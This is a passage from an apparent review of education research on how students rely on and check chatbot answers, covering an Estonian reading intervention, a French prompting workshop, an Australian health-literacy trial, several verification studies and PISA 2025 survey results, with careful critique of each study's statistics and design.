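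The acceptance rates would probably change, because students who found a chatbot reliable might accept more of its advice. The calculation still shows how harmful the long text's effect could be with a fairly reliable chatbot.

### How much 36 students can show

The claim in the paper's title that the text "does not reduce" over-reliance is stronger than the data allow. Judging by each group's average and spread, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 27-point drop in acceptance of wrong advice to a 13-point rise. The observed difference was a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25), and a study would need about 250 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that size. Puppart and Aru call for larger studies and expect that the effect would not be large, but their data can't rule out a large one.

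The reported p-value for wrong advice, 0.236, also appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided value would be about 0.47. Neither is close to significant, so the conclusion stays the same.

The finding about right advice is firmer but still imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2 to 33 points. Puppart and Aru find it hard to explain. They reject the idea that seeing ChatGPT's mistakes put students off its advice in general, because students should then have accepted less wrong advice too. General distrust remains the simplest explanation, though, because students did accept less wrong advice, by 7 points, and the study is too small to distinguish that fall from one of 18 points.

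The way Puppart and Aru excluded students may have exaggerated that distrust. They dropped five students for reading the long text in under 30 seconds, which is a lot when only 19 remain, and they mention no similar rule for the short text. Students who rush through a text may also rush through puzzles and accept whatever answer is on the screen. Removing them from only one group could make that group look more sceptical than the text made it.

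The short text praises ChatGPT's grasp of language and its usefulness without mentioning errors, so it may have raised students' trust. A third group that read nothing about ChatGPT would have shown how much of the difference came from the warnings and how much from the praise.

Students could also decline the recommendation without thinking it was wrong. Some may have wanted to solve the puzzle themselves, which the long text encourages by ending with a reminder that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for thinking". But Puppart and Aru left ChatGPT's answer out of the four options to stop students from automatically saying no, so anyone who declined correct advice could no longer get the puzzle right. In one puzzle, a lion is hidden in one of three rooms, and ChatGPT correctly put it in the third. Sixteen students declined the advice, and any of them who then worked out the right room would have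 found it missing from the list. Puppart and Aru counted this as a failure, although in ordinary homework the student would have lost a few minutes and learned something.

Students saw ChatGPT's advice as a screenshot, so they couldn't follow two of the long text's three tips, which were to ask ChatGPT to try again and to ask it to explain a step. The third tip, to look up facts, doesn't help with a logic puzzle. Checking the answer against the puzzle would have helped, but the text doesn't mention it. Students may also behave differently in a live conversation. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students who used ChatGPT on quiz problems, found that they ignored right advice and got the answer wrong in 14.6 percent of attempts, and followed wrong advice in about 4 percent. Those are shares of all attempts, so the second figure may be low only because ChatGPT seldom gave wrong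 advice.

The puzzles are dated, because the leading systems of 2026 solve far harder problems. Anyone repeating the experiment would struggle to find four puzzles at this level that such a system gets wrong. It still matters whether students can judge a convincing solution to a harder problem, but the long text's warning about simple maths would now mostly lead them to doubt correct answers.

### Brief lessons with better results

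Two earlier experiments with short texts had more success, according to Puppart and Aru. In 2021, Chiang and Yin warned participants that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data, and participants then accepted wrong advice significantly less often. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that spending five minutes on a text about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial, testing two short lessons on 592 Australian adults who used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group watched an animation lasting 3 minutes and 40 seconds, another saw seven images with the same messages, and a control group saw an infographic about healthy eating. Everyone then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT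 each of seven health questions, from 1 (definitely avoid) to 5 (definitely try). Four questions were general, such as "What is gout?", and three asked for personal advice, such as whether an uncle should take corticosteroids for his gout.

| | Animation | Images | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would ask general questions (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Would ask for personal advice (1–5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
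| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

Both lessons lowered people's trust in ChatGPT, but only on the questions that the lessons had described as risky. People remained just as willing to ask it the general questions. In Estonia, by contrast, students became more likely to reject correct advice.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because participants in the Australian trial only said which questions they would ask and didn't have to judge the answers. Someone who decides it is fine to ask what gout is may still get a wrong answer and believe it. Ayre and colleagues also point out that intentions may not turn into behaviour. The test came straight after the lesson, and the images had included examples of questions to try or avoid, so participants may partly have been repeating what they had just seen.

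### Why the results might differ

The Australian lessons gave people a way to sort questions, but the Estonian text gave students little help with this. *What's the best way to use ChatGPT for health questions?*, on the Sydney Health Literacy Lab website, works through a family's questions about gout and labels each one "try" or "avoid", with a reason. Asking for a general description of the illness is fine, for example, but ChatGPT may have too little information about a patient to interpret a blood test. The Estonian text names maths and logic as weak points, which covers all eight puzzles, so students who took it seriously had reason to doubt every solution, but no more reason to doubt the four wrong ones than the others. The warning that errors are unpredictable was probably accurate in 2024, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

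Chiang and Yin's warning also fits this explanation, because it described when the AI was likely to fail. Puppart and Aru describe Morrill and Noetel's text only as a way to improve AI literacy, so it's unclear whether that text did the same.

The puzzles were also a harder test. Recognising a request for medical advice takes a few seconds, but judging ChatGPT's solution to the puzzle about two wrong clocks takes nearly as much work as solving it. A student who can't solve the puzzle won't learn how from a page about next-word prediction. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) suggests that skill in maths and logic may matter as much as knowledge of machine learning when people judge an AI's recommendations.

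Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier experiments. A short warning might do less to change how much people rely on a tool they already use and like. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Australian participants had all used ChatGPT in the previous six months and their trust fell after less than four minutes. Chance is another serious possibility. With only 36 students, the study could easily have missed a benefit like the one in the earlier experiments, though that wouldn't explain why rejection of correct advice rose in Estonia but fell in Morrill and Noetel's study.

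Puppart and Aru recommend that future texts also describe the tasks on which ChatGPT is reliable. A trial could test this by giving some students the Estonian text and others a text of the same length that lists which kinds of puzzle ChatGPT usually gets right and which it gets wrong. If the second group accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, the Estonian text's lack of detail would be a likely cause of its poor results.

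## The French experiment: a two-hour workshop with practice

Puppart and Aru's students read about ChatGPT's errors but got no practice in dealing with them. In a French experiment, younger pupils had two hours of explanation and practice. Two days later, they followed up on poor questions roughly twice as often as pupils who had not attended the workshop, and they wrote slightly better solutions to science problems. But the experiment was about vague questions and incomplete answers, so it doesn't show whether the pupils would have caught a false answer.

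### How untrained pupils used ChatGPT

The workshop grew out of an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In *The Illusion of Understanding*, Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025) gave 63 pupils aged 14 and 15, from four schools in south-western France, six science problems to solve with ChatGPT 3.5. Each problem came on paper with a picture and a suggested prompt (the text a user types into a chatbot). Some of the prompts were good and others were deliberately vague. Pupils said whether they thought each prompt was good, then used it or wrote their own. They rated each of ChatGPT's answers, then explained the solution in up to three sentences.

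The pupils did little better than chance at telling good suggestions from vague ones. Even when they judged a suggestion poor, they used it about three times out of four. They also tended to stop after one answer. Only 14 of the 63 pupils ever asked a follow-up question, and the whole group's 378 problems produced just 22 follow-ups. About half of the final explanations were good.

The researchers sorted ChatGPT's answers into those that explained something and those that were vague or superficial. Pupils rated 71.4 percent of the vague answers 2 or 3 out of 3, almost the same as for the good answers (75.9 percent). Abdelghani and colleagues treat both ratings as a sign that the pupil found the answer useful. This is a little unfair to the pupils, because a 2 meant that the information was general or incomplete and didn't fully help, which describes a vague answer fairly well. Some of them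 had probably noticed that something was missing but didn't ask for it.

Asking again would probably have helped, since pupils who followed up vague answers tended to write better explanations.

### Prompts with something missing

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a workshop could change this. The study included 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at one middle school, of whom 76 took the workshop and 40 didn't. One of the researchers described the programme in the slides of a talk, *IA générative, société et éducation* (Oudeyer, 2025). The first part covered how chatbots work and what they are good at, the second covered their problems and where these come from, and the third covered responsible use. Pupils watched a video about LLMs, saw an example of a ChatGPT error, took a quiz, and rewrote prompts in groups of two or three.

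Much of the explanation, including hallucinations and bias, would have been familiar to the Estonian students. The practical advice was to give the chatbot enough context, ask for step-by-step explanations, ask targeted follow-up questions, and check that answers are plausible and consistent.

Two days later, both groups had 90 minutes to solve six science problems from the same pool as the earlier study. They mostly used GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and switched to other chatbots when the website failed. Each problem again came with a suggested prompt, but three of the six prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and the researchers didn't tell the pupils this.

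In one problem, a girl called Freya watches the moon every night. Pupils see pictures of her recent observations and have to work out which phase she will see in a week. The good prompt is "What moon phase do we see exactly one week after a waxing gibbous moon?" The poor one is "What will Freya see a week from now?" The poor prompt doesn't say who Freya is or what the moon looked like, so a chatbot without the worksheet can't work out the answer. A pupil can add the missing detail before sending the prompt, or ask a better question after getting a useless answer.

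In other pairs, the difference between the good and poor prompts is less clear. One problem asks why astronauts walk differently in space. The poor prompt asks what is responsible for the change in their walk, which a recent chatbot could answer well. The good prompt asks which force is responsible, so it gives away part of the solution. To write it, pupils would already need to understand some of the science, which training in prompts would not teach them.

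### What changed after the workshop

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Poor prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but the evidence is much stronger for the difference in follow-up questions (p < 0.001) than for the differences in accepting poor prompts (p = 0.044) and in scores (p = 0.040). The two groups asked follow-up questions about equally often after good prompts, so the workshop pupils weren't just asking more questions in general.

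Combining the first two rows shows roughly how often pupils settled for the first answer to a poor prompt. Out of 100 poor prompts, the comparison group would accept about 67 and leave 48 of those without a follow-up. The workshop group would accept about 52 and leave 21 of those without a follow-up.

The follow-up figures have changed since the first results came out. In October 2025, Oudeyer gave them as about 39 percent with the workshop and 24 percent without, a gap of about 15 points, which is half the gap in the later paper. The researchers may have changed how they counted or analysed the follow-ups. The workshop group still did much better by the earlier figures. Its pupils would have settled for the first answer to about 31 poor prompts in 100, compared with 51 without the workshop.

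Pupils who replace a poor prompt don't always write a better one. In the earlier study, pupils' own prompts led to good answers only 38.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.1 percent for the vague suggestions and 84.4 percent for the good ones. But Clerc and colleagues found that pupils in both groups did better on a problem when they rejected a poor prompt. When pupils rejected a good prompt, the comparison group scored lower but the workshop group did not, which suggests that the trained pupils had become better at writing their own.

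The workshop pupils also seem to have asked better follow-up questions. When they followed up on a poor prompt, their answers scored about five points higher out of 20, while the comparison group gained nothing from following up. Some of that difference may be because pupils who choose to follow up also take more care over their final answers.

The workshop raised scores by only about two thirds of a mark out of 12. GPT-4o marked the solutions to the six problems as wrong, partly right or right, for up to two marks each, after the researchers had compared its marks with those of human markers on about a tenth of the data. A randomly chosen workshop pupil would outscore a randomly chosen pupil from the other group about 62 percent of the time. The significance test compared the pupils' rankings. For the difference between the average scores, a 95 percent confidence interval calculated from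 the published figures runs from about −0.2 to 2.4 points, so the gain in scores is much less certain than the gain in follow-up questions.

### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Pupils could have accepted fewer poor prompts because they had become better at recognising them or because they had become warier of all suggestions. To separate the two, Clerc and colleagues used a measure called d′ ("d prime"), which compares the share of good prompts a pupil accepts with the share of poor ones. It converts each share into a position on a bell curve and takes the distance between the two positions. A pupil who accepts both kinds equally often scores zero, however trusting or suspicious they are.

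Suppose a pupil accepts 69 percent of good prompts and 50 percent of poor ones, which gives a d′ of 0.5. After a lesson, she is more suspicious and accepts 50 percent of the good prompts and 31 percent of the poor ones. She accepts fewer poor prompts, but her d′ is still 0.5 because she also rejects more good ones and is no better at telling the two apart.

The workshop group's d′ was slightly higher than the comparison group's, but not statistically significantly so. The workshop pupils also accepted fewer prompts overall, and the drop wasn't significantly bigger for poor prompts than for good ones. The difference between 51.5 percent and 66.7 percent therefore doesn't establish that they had become better at spotting poor prompts.

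Clerc and colleagues think the workshop mainly taught pupils what to do about their doubts. An untrained pupil may read the question about Freya, sense that something is missing and send it anyway, as most pupils in the earlier study did with prompts they had judged to be poor. A trained pupil with the same doubt adds the current phase of the moon or asks again. If this is right, a lesson can help even if it doesn't improve pupils' judgement, but only with problems they already notice, such as a reply that obviously doesn't answer the question. A false reply that sounds complete may not give them a reason to ask again.

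One result fits this explanation. In the workshop group, pupils with a higher d′ got better final scores, as they should if they were using their judgement. The comparison group showed no reliable link between the two. However, the strength of the link did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.072).

The results also don't rule out an improvement in pupils' judgement. Each pupil saw only three good prompts and three poor ones, so d′ was a very rough measure, and a real improvement could easily have gone undetected. It was also based on which prompts pupils accepted, so a pupil who saw that a prompt was poor but didn't bother to change it counted the same as one who saw nothing wrong. Abdelghani and colleagues had avoided this by calculating d′ from what pupils said about each prompt, whether or not they went on to use it.

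There is some evidence that the workshop pupils became better at judging answers. Both groups judged the chatbot's answers more accurately after good prompts than after poor ones, and the difference was larger in the workshop group (p = 0.012). But the analysis compared judgements by type of prompt, which is only a rough guide to whether an answer was good. In the earlier study, which used an older model, about one in six good prompts led to a poor answer, and nearly a third of the vague ones led to a good answer.

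### What the questionnaires missed

Before the test, all the pupils filled in a questionnaire about AI and another about how they monitor their own learning. Neither predicted their final scores (correlations of 0.01 and 0.04). The workshop group answered the AI questionnaire before and after the workshop, and their answers did not change significantly. A school that judged the workshop by this questionnaire would have concluded that it had no effect.

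In the earlier study, pupils who rated their own knowledge and experience of AI highly were worse at judging prompts, and those who said they kept track of their own learning were somewhat better. The second study found no link between either questionnaire and pupils' scores, so teachers shouldn't rely on such answers to decide who needs help.

The AI questionnaire includes statements such as "I know ChatGPT's limitations" and "ChatGPT's answers are accurate", and others about whether friends use it and whether it saves time. No statement is about whether pupils check its answers, so the result doesn't show that pupils who say they check are mistaken.

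### Weaknesses of the experiment

Clerc and colleagues do not report assigning pupils or classes to the workshop at random. The two groups came from the same school and gave similar answers to the AI questionnaire beforehand, but they took no science test at the start. If the workshop classes were already slightly better at science, that alone could explain the 1.1-point difference. It is less likely to explain the gap in follow-up questions, which was large and appeared only after poor prompts.

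The test took place near the end of the school year, and 27 of the pupils who had attended the workshop, about a quarter, were absent. If they were the least motivated, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was. The results also exclude any comparison pupils who were absent that day, which may reduce this bias. But workshop pupils had to attend twice in one week to be counted, while the others had to attend only once. The researchers also excluded 19 pupils who didn't finish all six problems.

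The comparison group had no lesson. Workshop pupils may have tried harder because they had just spent two hours with the researchers and could guess what the researchers hoped to see. A second group with a two-hour lesson on something else would have helped rule this out.

Testing pupils two days after a lesson is better than testing them straight away, but it gives little evidence of what they do a month later. Pupils also had reminders to think during the test, because for every problem an online form had them decide whether to use the suggested prompt and rate the chatbot's answer. Both groups used the form, so it can't explain the difference between them. But pupils don't have a form like that when they do their homework, and the workshop's effect might be smaller without it.

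The most serious gap is that the researchers didn't record whether pupils consulted an outside source to verify the chatbot's answers. Pupils had two browser tabs open, one for the chatbot and one for the form. A follow-up question works well when an answer is incomplete, because the chatbot can usually supply what is missing once it has the context, but it is a poor way to find out whether an answer is false. If a chatbot told a pupil that the wrong type of plastic was the easiest to recycle, the workshop's advice to look for plausible and consistent answers might not help, and the pupil would have to look it up.

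### Why it might have worked better than the Estonian text

| | French workshop | Estonian text |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 hours | 4.3 minutes on average |
| Practice | Rewriting prompts in small groups | None |
| Age | 13–15 | 18–19 |
| Test | Science problems with a live chatbot, two days later | Maths puzzles with screenshots of ChatGPT's solutions, straight afterwards |
| Outcome | Accepting poor prompts, asking follow-up questions, quality of the final answer | Accepting wrong advice, rejecting right advice |

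Practice may well explain the difference between the French and Estonian results. The French pupils rewrote prompts in the workshop and were then given prompts that needed rewriting, while the Estonian students read advice about asking ChatGPT again but had no chance to try it out. But the workshop was also nearly thirty times as long as the Estonian lesson, and two hours of explanation without practice might have worked too. Age could also matter, since the French 13-year-olds may have had more to learn about chatbots than the Estonian students, who were in their final year of school.

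The French task was also easier in one way, because a pupil can see in seconds that a question about Freya doesn't mention the moon. The mistakes in the maths solutions were usually harder to find.

The two studies differed in all of these ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Giving French pupils the Estonian text before the same six problems would at least hold the age, task and outcome constant. If they did as well as the workshop group, it would be hard to justify spending two hours of class time on the practice.

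The two results may also conflict less than they seem, because rejecting something good had different consequences in each experiment. In both, the trained students were less willing to accept what they were offered. French pupils who turned down a good prompt could write another one, and after the workshop this didn't reliably lower their marks. Estonian students had no way to recover a right answer once they had rejected it. If the French pupils had faced a mix of true and false answers with no chance to ask again, they too might have rejected more of the true ones.

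## What students do when checking is left to them

Most university students say they check what AI tells them. But when researchers watch learners use a chatbot, the learners accept many wrong answers and fail to use many right ones. The surveys and experiments mostly involve different students, so it is hard to measure the gap between what students say and what they do.

### What students say

In the summer of 2026, Fan and Liu questioned 313 university students in China for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026). While 91.6 percent agreed that they verify AI output, 74.4 percent thought they had got better at judging its accuracy. So at least one student in six claimed to check without claiming to have improved at judging accuracy, although some of them may have been good judges from the start.

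Interviews with 18 of the students show that they mean different things by "verify." One who was given invented references now asks for a link to each paper and checks whether the paper exists. Others redo calculations by hand or run the code. Another counts agreement between different AI responses as checking. All of these students could truthfully agree that they verify, as could someone who checks only one answer in ten.

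School pupils are less likely to say they check AI outputs. The National Literacy Trust's *Young people and teachers' use of generative AI to support literacy* (2025) covers 32,757 AI users aged 13 to 18 in the UK, of whom 42.8 percent said they checked outputs because they could be wrong and 25.1 percent admitted to "just copying" for homework. The figures in the trust's 2024 report, *Children, young people and teachers' use of generative AI to support literacy*, were 39.9 and 20.9 percent, so both checking and copying became slightly more common. Few pupils would falsely admit to copying, so the true share who copy is probably at least a quarter.

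A vaguely worded survey question about checking could also count students who do the opposite and use AI to check their own work. Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed 1,017 American teenagers and found that they used AI for schoolwork nearly as often to get direct answers as to brainstorm or check work. O'Brien and colleagues cite a physics lab study in which students mainly used a chatbot to verify their own answers, which meant treating the chatbot's answers as correct.

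### Asking the same chatbot again

Shoufan and Esmaeil asked the 63 engineering students in their study to describe how they identify hallucinations. The replies contained 96 usable comments, of which 46 percent mentioned some form of verification. The rest were about answers that looked wrong, for example because they were illogical, too general or oddly long. Those signs help students catch clumsy errors but not fluent, plausible ones.

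Of the comments about verification, 70 percent described using another source, such as lecture slides, a textbook or a run of the code, and 30 percent described going back to the same model. About a third of all the comments therefore described an independent check. These are shares of comments, not students, and don't show how often anyone used each method.

Students who went back to the model asked the question again, asked it to elaborate, or asked for its sources or confidence level. One reasoned that if the answer changes each time, the model is probably guessing. This reasoning is sound, and asking again would have shown that DeepSeek-V3 was unreliable on one researcher's birthday, for which it gave three different dates. But an answer that stays the same may still be wrong, because a model can repeat a mistake.

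Suppose a chatbot has picked up a common misconception from its training text and gives the same wrong answer nine times out of ten. A student who asks three times has about a 73 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of getting that answer every time, which would probably make the student more confident in it. Asking again therefore catches some guesses but tends to confirm errors the model makes consistently.

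The other methods are also unreliable. A model asked to elaborate can justify a wrong answer line by line, as one did with the coffee riddle. When asked for sources, it can make them up. When asked how confident it is, it generates more text, and the student has no independent way to know whether the stated confidence is justified. Asking a second chatbot is a slightly better test, but two models trained on similar text may reproduce the same misconception.

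### Right and wrong advice in a quiz

The field study *Do Students Rely on AI?* recorded what students did when nobody had told them to look for errors. At an American university in autumn 2023, students who normally solved problems with help from other students were given ChatGPT-4 instead for the first half hour of a session. The researchers analysed 182 students' 315 conversations, each about one quiz problem in maths, physics, chemistry, economics or public health. They used GPT-4o to label whether ChatGPT had been right, whether its replies were relevant and whether the student had followed them. Teaching assistants marked the quiz answers.

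| ChatGPT's replies | Student followed them | Student ignored them |
|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant (212) | 131, of whom 65 got the problem right | 81, of whom 35 got it right |
| Right but beside the point (47) | 2, of whom 1 got it right | 45, of whom 6 got it right |
| Wrong (56) | 30, of whom 17 got it right | 26, of whom 9 got it right |

These counts come from the paper's table of results. The table lists one case in which students followed right but irrelevant advice and failed, but a note beneath it lists 46. The table is almost certainly correct, because its counts add up to 315 only if that figure is one. The 46 is the count for students who ignored right, relevant advice and failed, so someone probably copied it into the note by mistake.

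Students were about as likely to ignore ChatGPT's right and relevant advice (46 of 212 cases, or 22 percent) as to follow its wrong advice and fail (13 of 56, or 23 percent). The researchers conclude that students did not over-rely on ChatGPT, because 46 is far more than 13. But ChatGPT was right and relevant almost four times as often as it was wrong, so students had many more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice.

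Students followed 62 percent of ChatGPT's right, relevant advice and 54 percent of its wrong advice. With so few wrong answers, chance could easily produce that eight-point difference. The students ignored a lot of what ChatGPT told them, but there is little sign that they were more sceptical when it was wrong.

The label "wrong" is rough, however. More than half of the students who followed wrong advice still got the problem right, a higher share than among students who followed right advice. One likely reason is that the researchers told GPT-4o to label a conversation wrong if it contained any wrong answer, so a student could have followed a correct reply elsewhere in the same conversation. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human labels more than 85 percent of the time, but the researchers tested this on only about 25 conversations.

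The most common outcome, which occurred 66 times, was that a student followed correct advice and still got the problem wrong. In one case, ChatGPT correctly explained that a change in entropy is the heat divided by the temperature. The formula needs the temperature in kelvin, but the student divided by 20, the temperature in Celsius. Another student who received the same formula divided by 293, the temperature in kelvin, and got the problem right. Checking ChatGPT's formula would not have caught the first student's mistake, because the formula was correct.

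Students did worst when ChatGPT's replies were right but beside the point. They gave only seven correct answers in 47 such conversations. Some had left the problem out of their prompts. One asked whether "this" could be solved with L'Hôpital's rule, a method from calculus, without saying what "this" was. The French pupils' workshop covered this kind of mistake, which a lesson on hallucinations would not.

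### Programming advice with planted mistakes

Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, controlled the errors more closely by writing the advice themselves. They gave 50 undergraduates on computing courses 14 Python programming problems, each with a recommendation from an AI chatbot. Eight recommendations were correct, and the other six each contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing bracket or a loop that stops at the wrong point. Students could ask the chatbot follow-up questions before deciding whether to use the advice.

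The researchers counted a decision as good if the student accepted sound advice or rejected flawed advice. Students tended to make more good decisions if they were confident programmers (r = 0.333), rated their programming knowledge highly (r = 0.370) or enjoyed thinking problems through (r = 0.371). These correlations are moderate, and students rated themselves on all three traits.

Students who rated their programming knowledge higher tended to reject less of the sound advice (r = −0.439), but no measure taken beforehand, including that rating, was significantly related to accepting flawed advice. So the more knowledgeable students seem to have done better mainly because they recognised good advice. But with only 50 students, a correlation weaker than about 0.28 would not have been significant, so knowledge may also have helped them reject some of the flawed advice.

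Pitts and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with decisions and found that several measures, including AI literacy and worries about AI's mistakes and about becoming dependent on it, didn't predict over-reliance. The French pupils' answers about AI didn't predict their scores either. In contrast, Hossain (2026) surveyed 382 American students for *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* and found that AI literacy predicted how they used AI in their writing. Hossain classed 34.3 percent as "Strategic" users, who are selective and critical, and only 4.5 percent as "Dependent". But these students reported both their literacy and their use of AI in a questionnaire, and people who like to present themselves as careful may do so in both places.

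Just after the task, students rated how readily they had accepted AI suggestions without understanding or questioning them. Their ratings were only weakly related to how much flawed advice they had accepted (r = 0.355), accounting for about 13 percent of the variation. The sample is small enough that the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6. These students answered while the task was fresh in their minds, so a survey that asks about months of homework probably gets less accurate answers.

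Students who accepted more flawed advice also trusted the chatbot more afterwards (r = 0.441) and were more satisfied with it. Pitts and colleagues suggest a loop in which each unnoticed error makes the student more trusting and therefore less careful. The data are consistent with such a loop, but students who noticed no errors may simply have had no reason to rate the chatbot lower.

### Learning from a chatbot that makes mistakes

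A wrong explanation can leave a student believing something false. Tiffany Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, using an introductory statistics chatbot programmed to make specific factual errors about the material. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) gives the main results for the 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners.

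The conditions favoured checking. Participants could use an online textbook and a search engine while they worked through practice problems. Every reply had a button below it for reporting problems, and participants had been told to use it and could earn a small bonus for doing so. Yet they had only about a 15 percent chance of successfully reporting an error.

Some participants may have noticed an error and not reported it, but their scores on the practice problems suggest that most believed what they read. Those whose chatbot made errors got 25 to 30 percent of the problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for those whose chatbot made none. The errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability. The researchers describe the design as quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, though probably not by enough to explain such a large gap in scores. The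 errors were about the topics participants were practising, and mistakes on side issues would presumably do less damage.

Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already knew. The Greek students who had seen ChatGPT's errors similarly planned to protect themselves by asking mainly about familiar topics. In the statistics study, errors got through because beginners often knew too little to notice a conflict or had learned something wrong themselves. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Participants who trusted it less reported its errors more often.

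In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Tiffany Li, Song and colleagues (2026) changed the chatbot instead of the learners. A version that always sounded uncertain led people to adopt fewer wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed. Learners couldn't use its tone to tell which answers to doubt, because it sounded uncertain about all of them. A less wordy version helped people spot logical errors, but they didn't consult other sources any more often.

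One experiment found that learners can improve even when all their feedback is wrong. Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to maths feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to no feedback. Those whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly, and by more than those who got none. They were also more confused and spent longer on the problems. The researchers think these learners noticed the errors and learned from working out what was wrong.

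That is plausible, because earlier research has found that students can learn from correcting faulty solutions. The condition in which the chatbot was always wrong is also the least realistic, because students would soon notice. The researchers report no significant improvement in the group whose feedback was wrong half the time, which had to judge each piece separately. Real chatbots are wrong far less often, but their errors are also mixed in with right answers.

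### Why the results differ

Subject knowledge comes up in almost all of these studies. In the statistics study, errors harmed practice results more for people with little prior knowledge, and in the maths study, learners who knew more were better at recognising wrong feedback. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which students with a weak grasp of physics, or of how LLMs work, were more likely to believe ChatGPT's answers. One of Fan and Liu's interviewees, who had accepted a wrong answer about the unfamiliar subject of tax law, concluded that judging AI output depends on understanding the field.

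In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people answered questions using a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, those who said they were familiar with the topic gave fewer correct answers than those who didn't. The researchers conclude that people had misjudged their own familiarity.

Real knowledge of a subject does help, so teaching it is part of preparing students to use AI. Tiffany Li suggests holding chatbots back until students have learned the basics of a topic. This is sensible for a course, though it would be hard to enforce at home, and students would still need to check. In *VArsity*, 30 engineering students knew they were looking for mistakes in ChatGPT's solution, but together they found only 50 out of a possible 90, or 56 percent.

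That is still far more than the 15 percent in the statistics study, likely in part because the engineering students knew there were errors to find. The statistics learners knew only that they could report a problem if they saw one, which is more like doing homework. The engineering students also had more training in their subject and examined one solution instead of a whole conversation, so we can't tell from the two figures how much of the difference comes from knowing about the errors.

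A general warning that an AI can make mistakes is much weaker than knowing that a particular solution contains them. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) tested such a warning on 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 in Tokyo, who practised equations with a cartoon fox as their tutor. A randomly chosen group saw a message that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others saw only a request to read its messages carefully.

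The pupils who were warned about their tutor, the fox, asked it for more hints (about 1.09 per step compared with 0.75), but they didn't make significantly fewer mistakes or spend significantly longer on each step. All the fox's hints were correct, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped pupils catch a wrong one.

Time and stakes probably matter too, but none of these studies varied them. The students who took the quiz had half an hour with ChatGPT, which left little time to look anything up. The programmers received extra credit for taking part, and the statistics learners could earn only a small bonus for reporting errors. A student whose degree depends on an essay has a stronger reason to check, but she may also have a deadline the next morning that pushes her to finish without checking.

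It is not known how many of these students had been taught to check. The quiz and programming students got no lesson on checking as part of the research, and the Tokyo pupils got a pop-up message. The closest figure is from Fan and Liu, where 61.0 percent of students agreed that university teaching or workshops had helped them develop their AI skills. That teaching could have been about verification or about generating images, which is what one interviewee remembered. These studies therefore show mainly what students do without much training, and they can't show that lessons on checking fail.

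Students may not ask for such lessons either. When Fan and Liu asked students how universities could help, only nine of the 83 who made suggestions mentioned learning to evaluate and verify AI output.

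## PISA 2025: chatbot use, lessons on checking and test scores

Most research on unprompted checking leaves out what students had already learned about AI. PISA 2025, the latest round of the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, helps fill that gap because the OECD asked students how often they use chatbots for schoolwork and whether they assess AI output in lessons. Students who used chatbots for school tasks scored about 20 points lower in science, on average, than students who didn't. After adjusting for students' and schools' socio-economic profile, the OECD found no average link between lessons on assessing AI output and science scores, although press coverage reported that daily users did better if they had such lessons.

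### The test and the questions

The OECD has run PISA every few years since 2000. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025, according to *PISA 2025* (Schleicher, 2026), a summary by the OECD's education director released with the results in September 2026. Students don't revise for the test, and it doesn't affect their grades.

The main subject in 2025 was science. OECD's *What is PISA?* defines science proficiency as the ability to engage with scientific issues and ideas and use them to make informed decisions. Twenty points equal roughly a year of learning. The test overlaps somewhat with checking, since students at the minimum proficiency level can judge simple claims and sources, but it doesn't show whether they can tell a right chatbot answer from a wrong one.

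In the questionnaire, students said how often they used AI chatbots such as ChatGPT for four purposes: "to summarise a text I had to read", "to conduct preliminary research on a new topic", "to draft texts for writing assignments" and "to help me learn". The answers ranged from "never or almost never" to "every day or almost every day". The last purpose is vague and could cover both a student who has a chatbot test her on photosynthesis and one who has it do the worksheet.

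The OECD (2026) explains in its results for Spain that its measure of lessons counts students who "assess the quality of information generated by Artificial Intelligence chatbots" in class at least sometimes. This wording covers more than verification, since a class could assess quality by looking up every reference in an AI answer or by voting on which of two AI summaries reads better.

### How chatbot users scored

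Across OECD countries, 46 percent of students use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. *Student school life and beyond*, the OECD chapter with the detailed findings on AI, reports that only 14 percent never or almost never use them for any of the four purposes.

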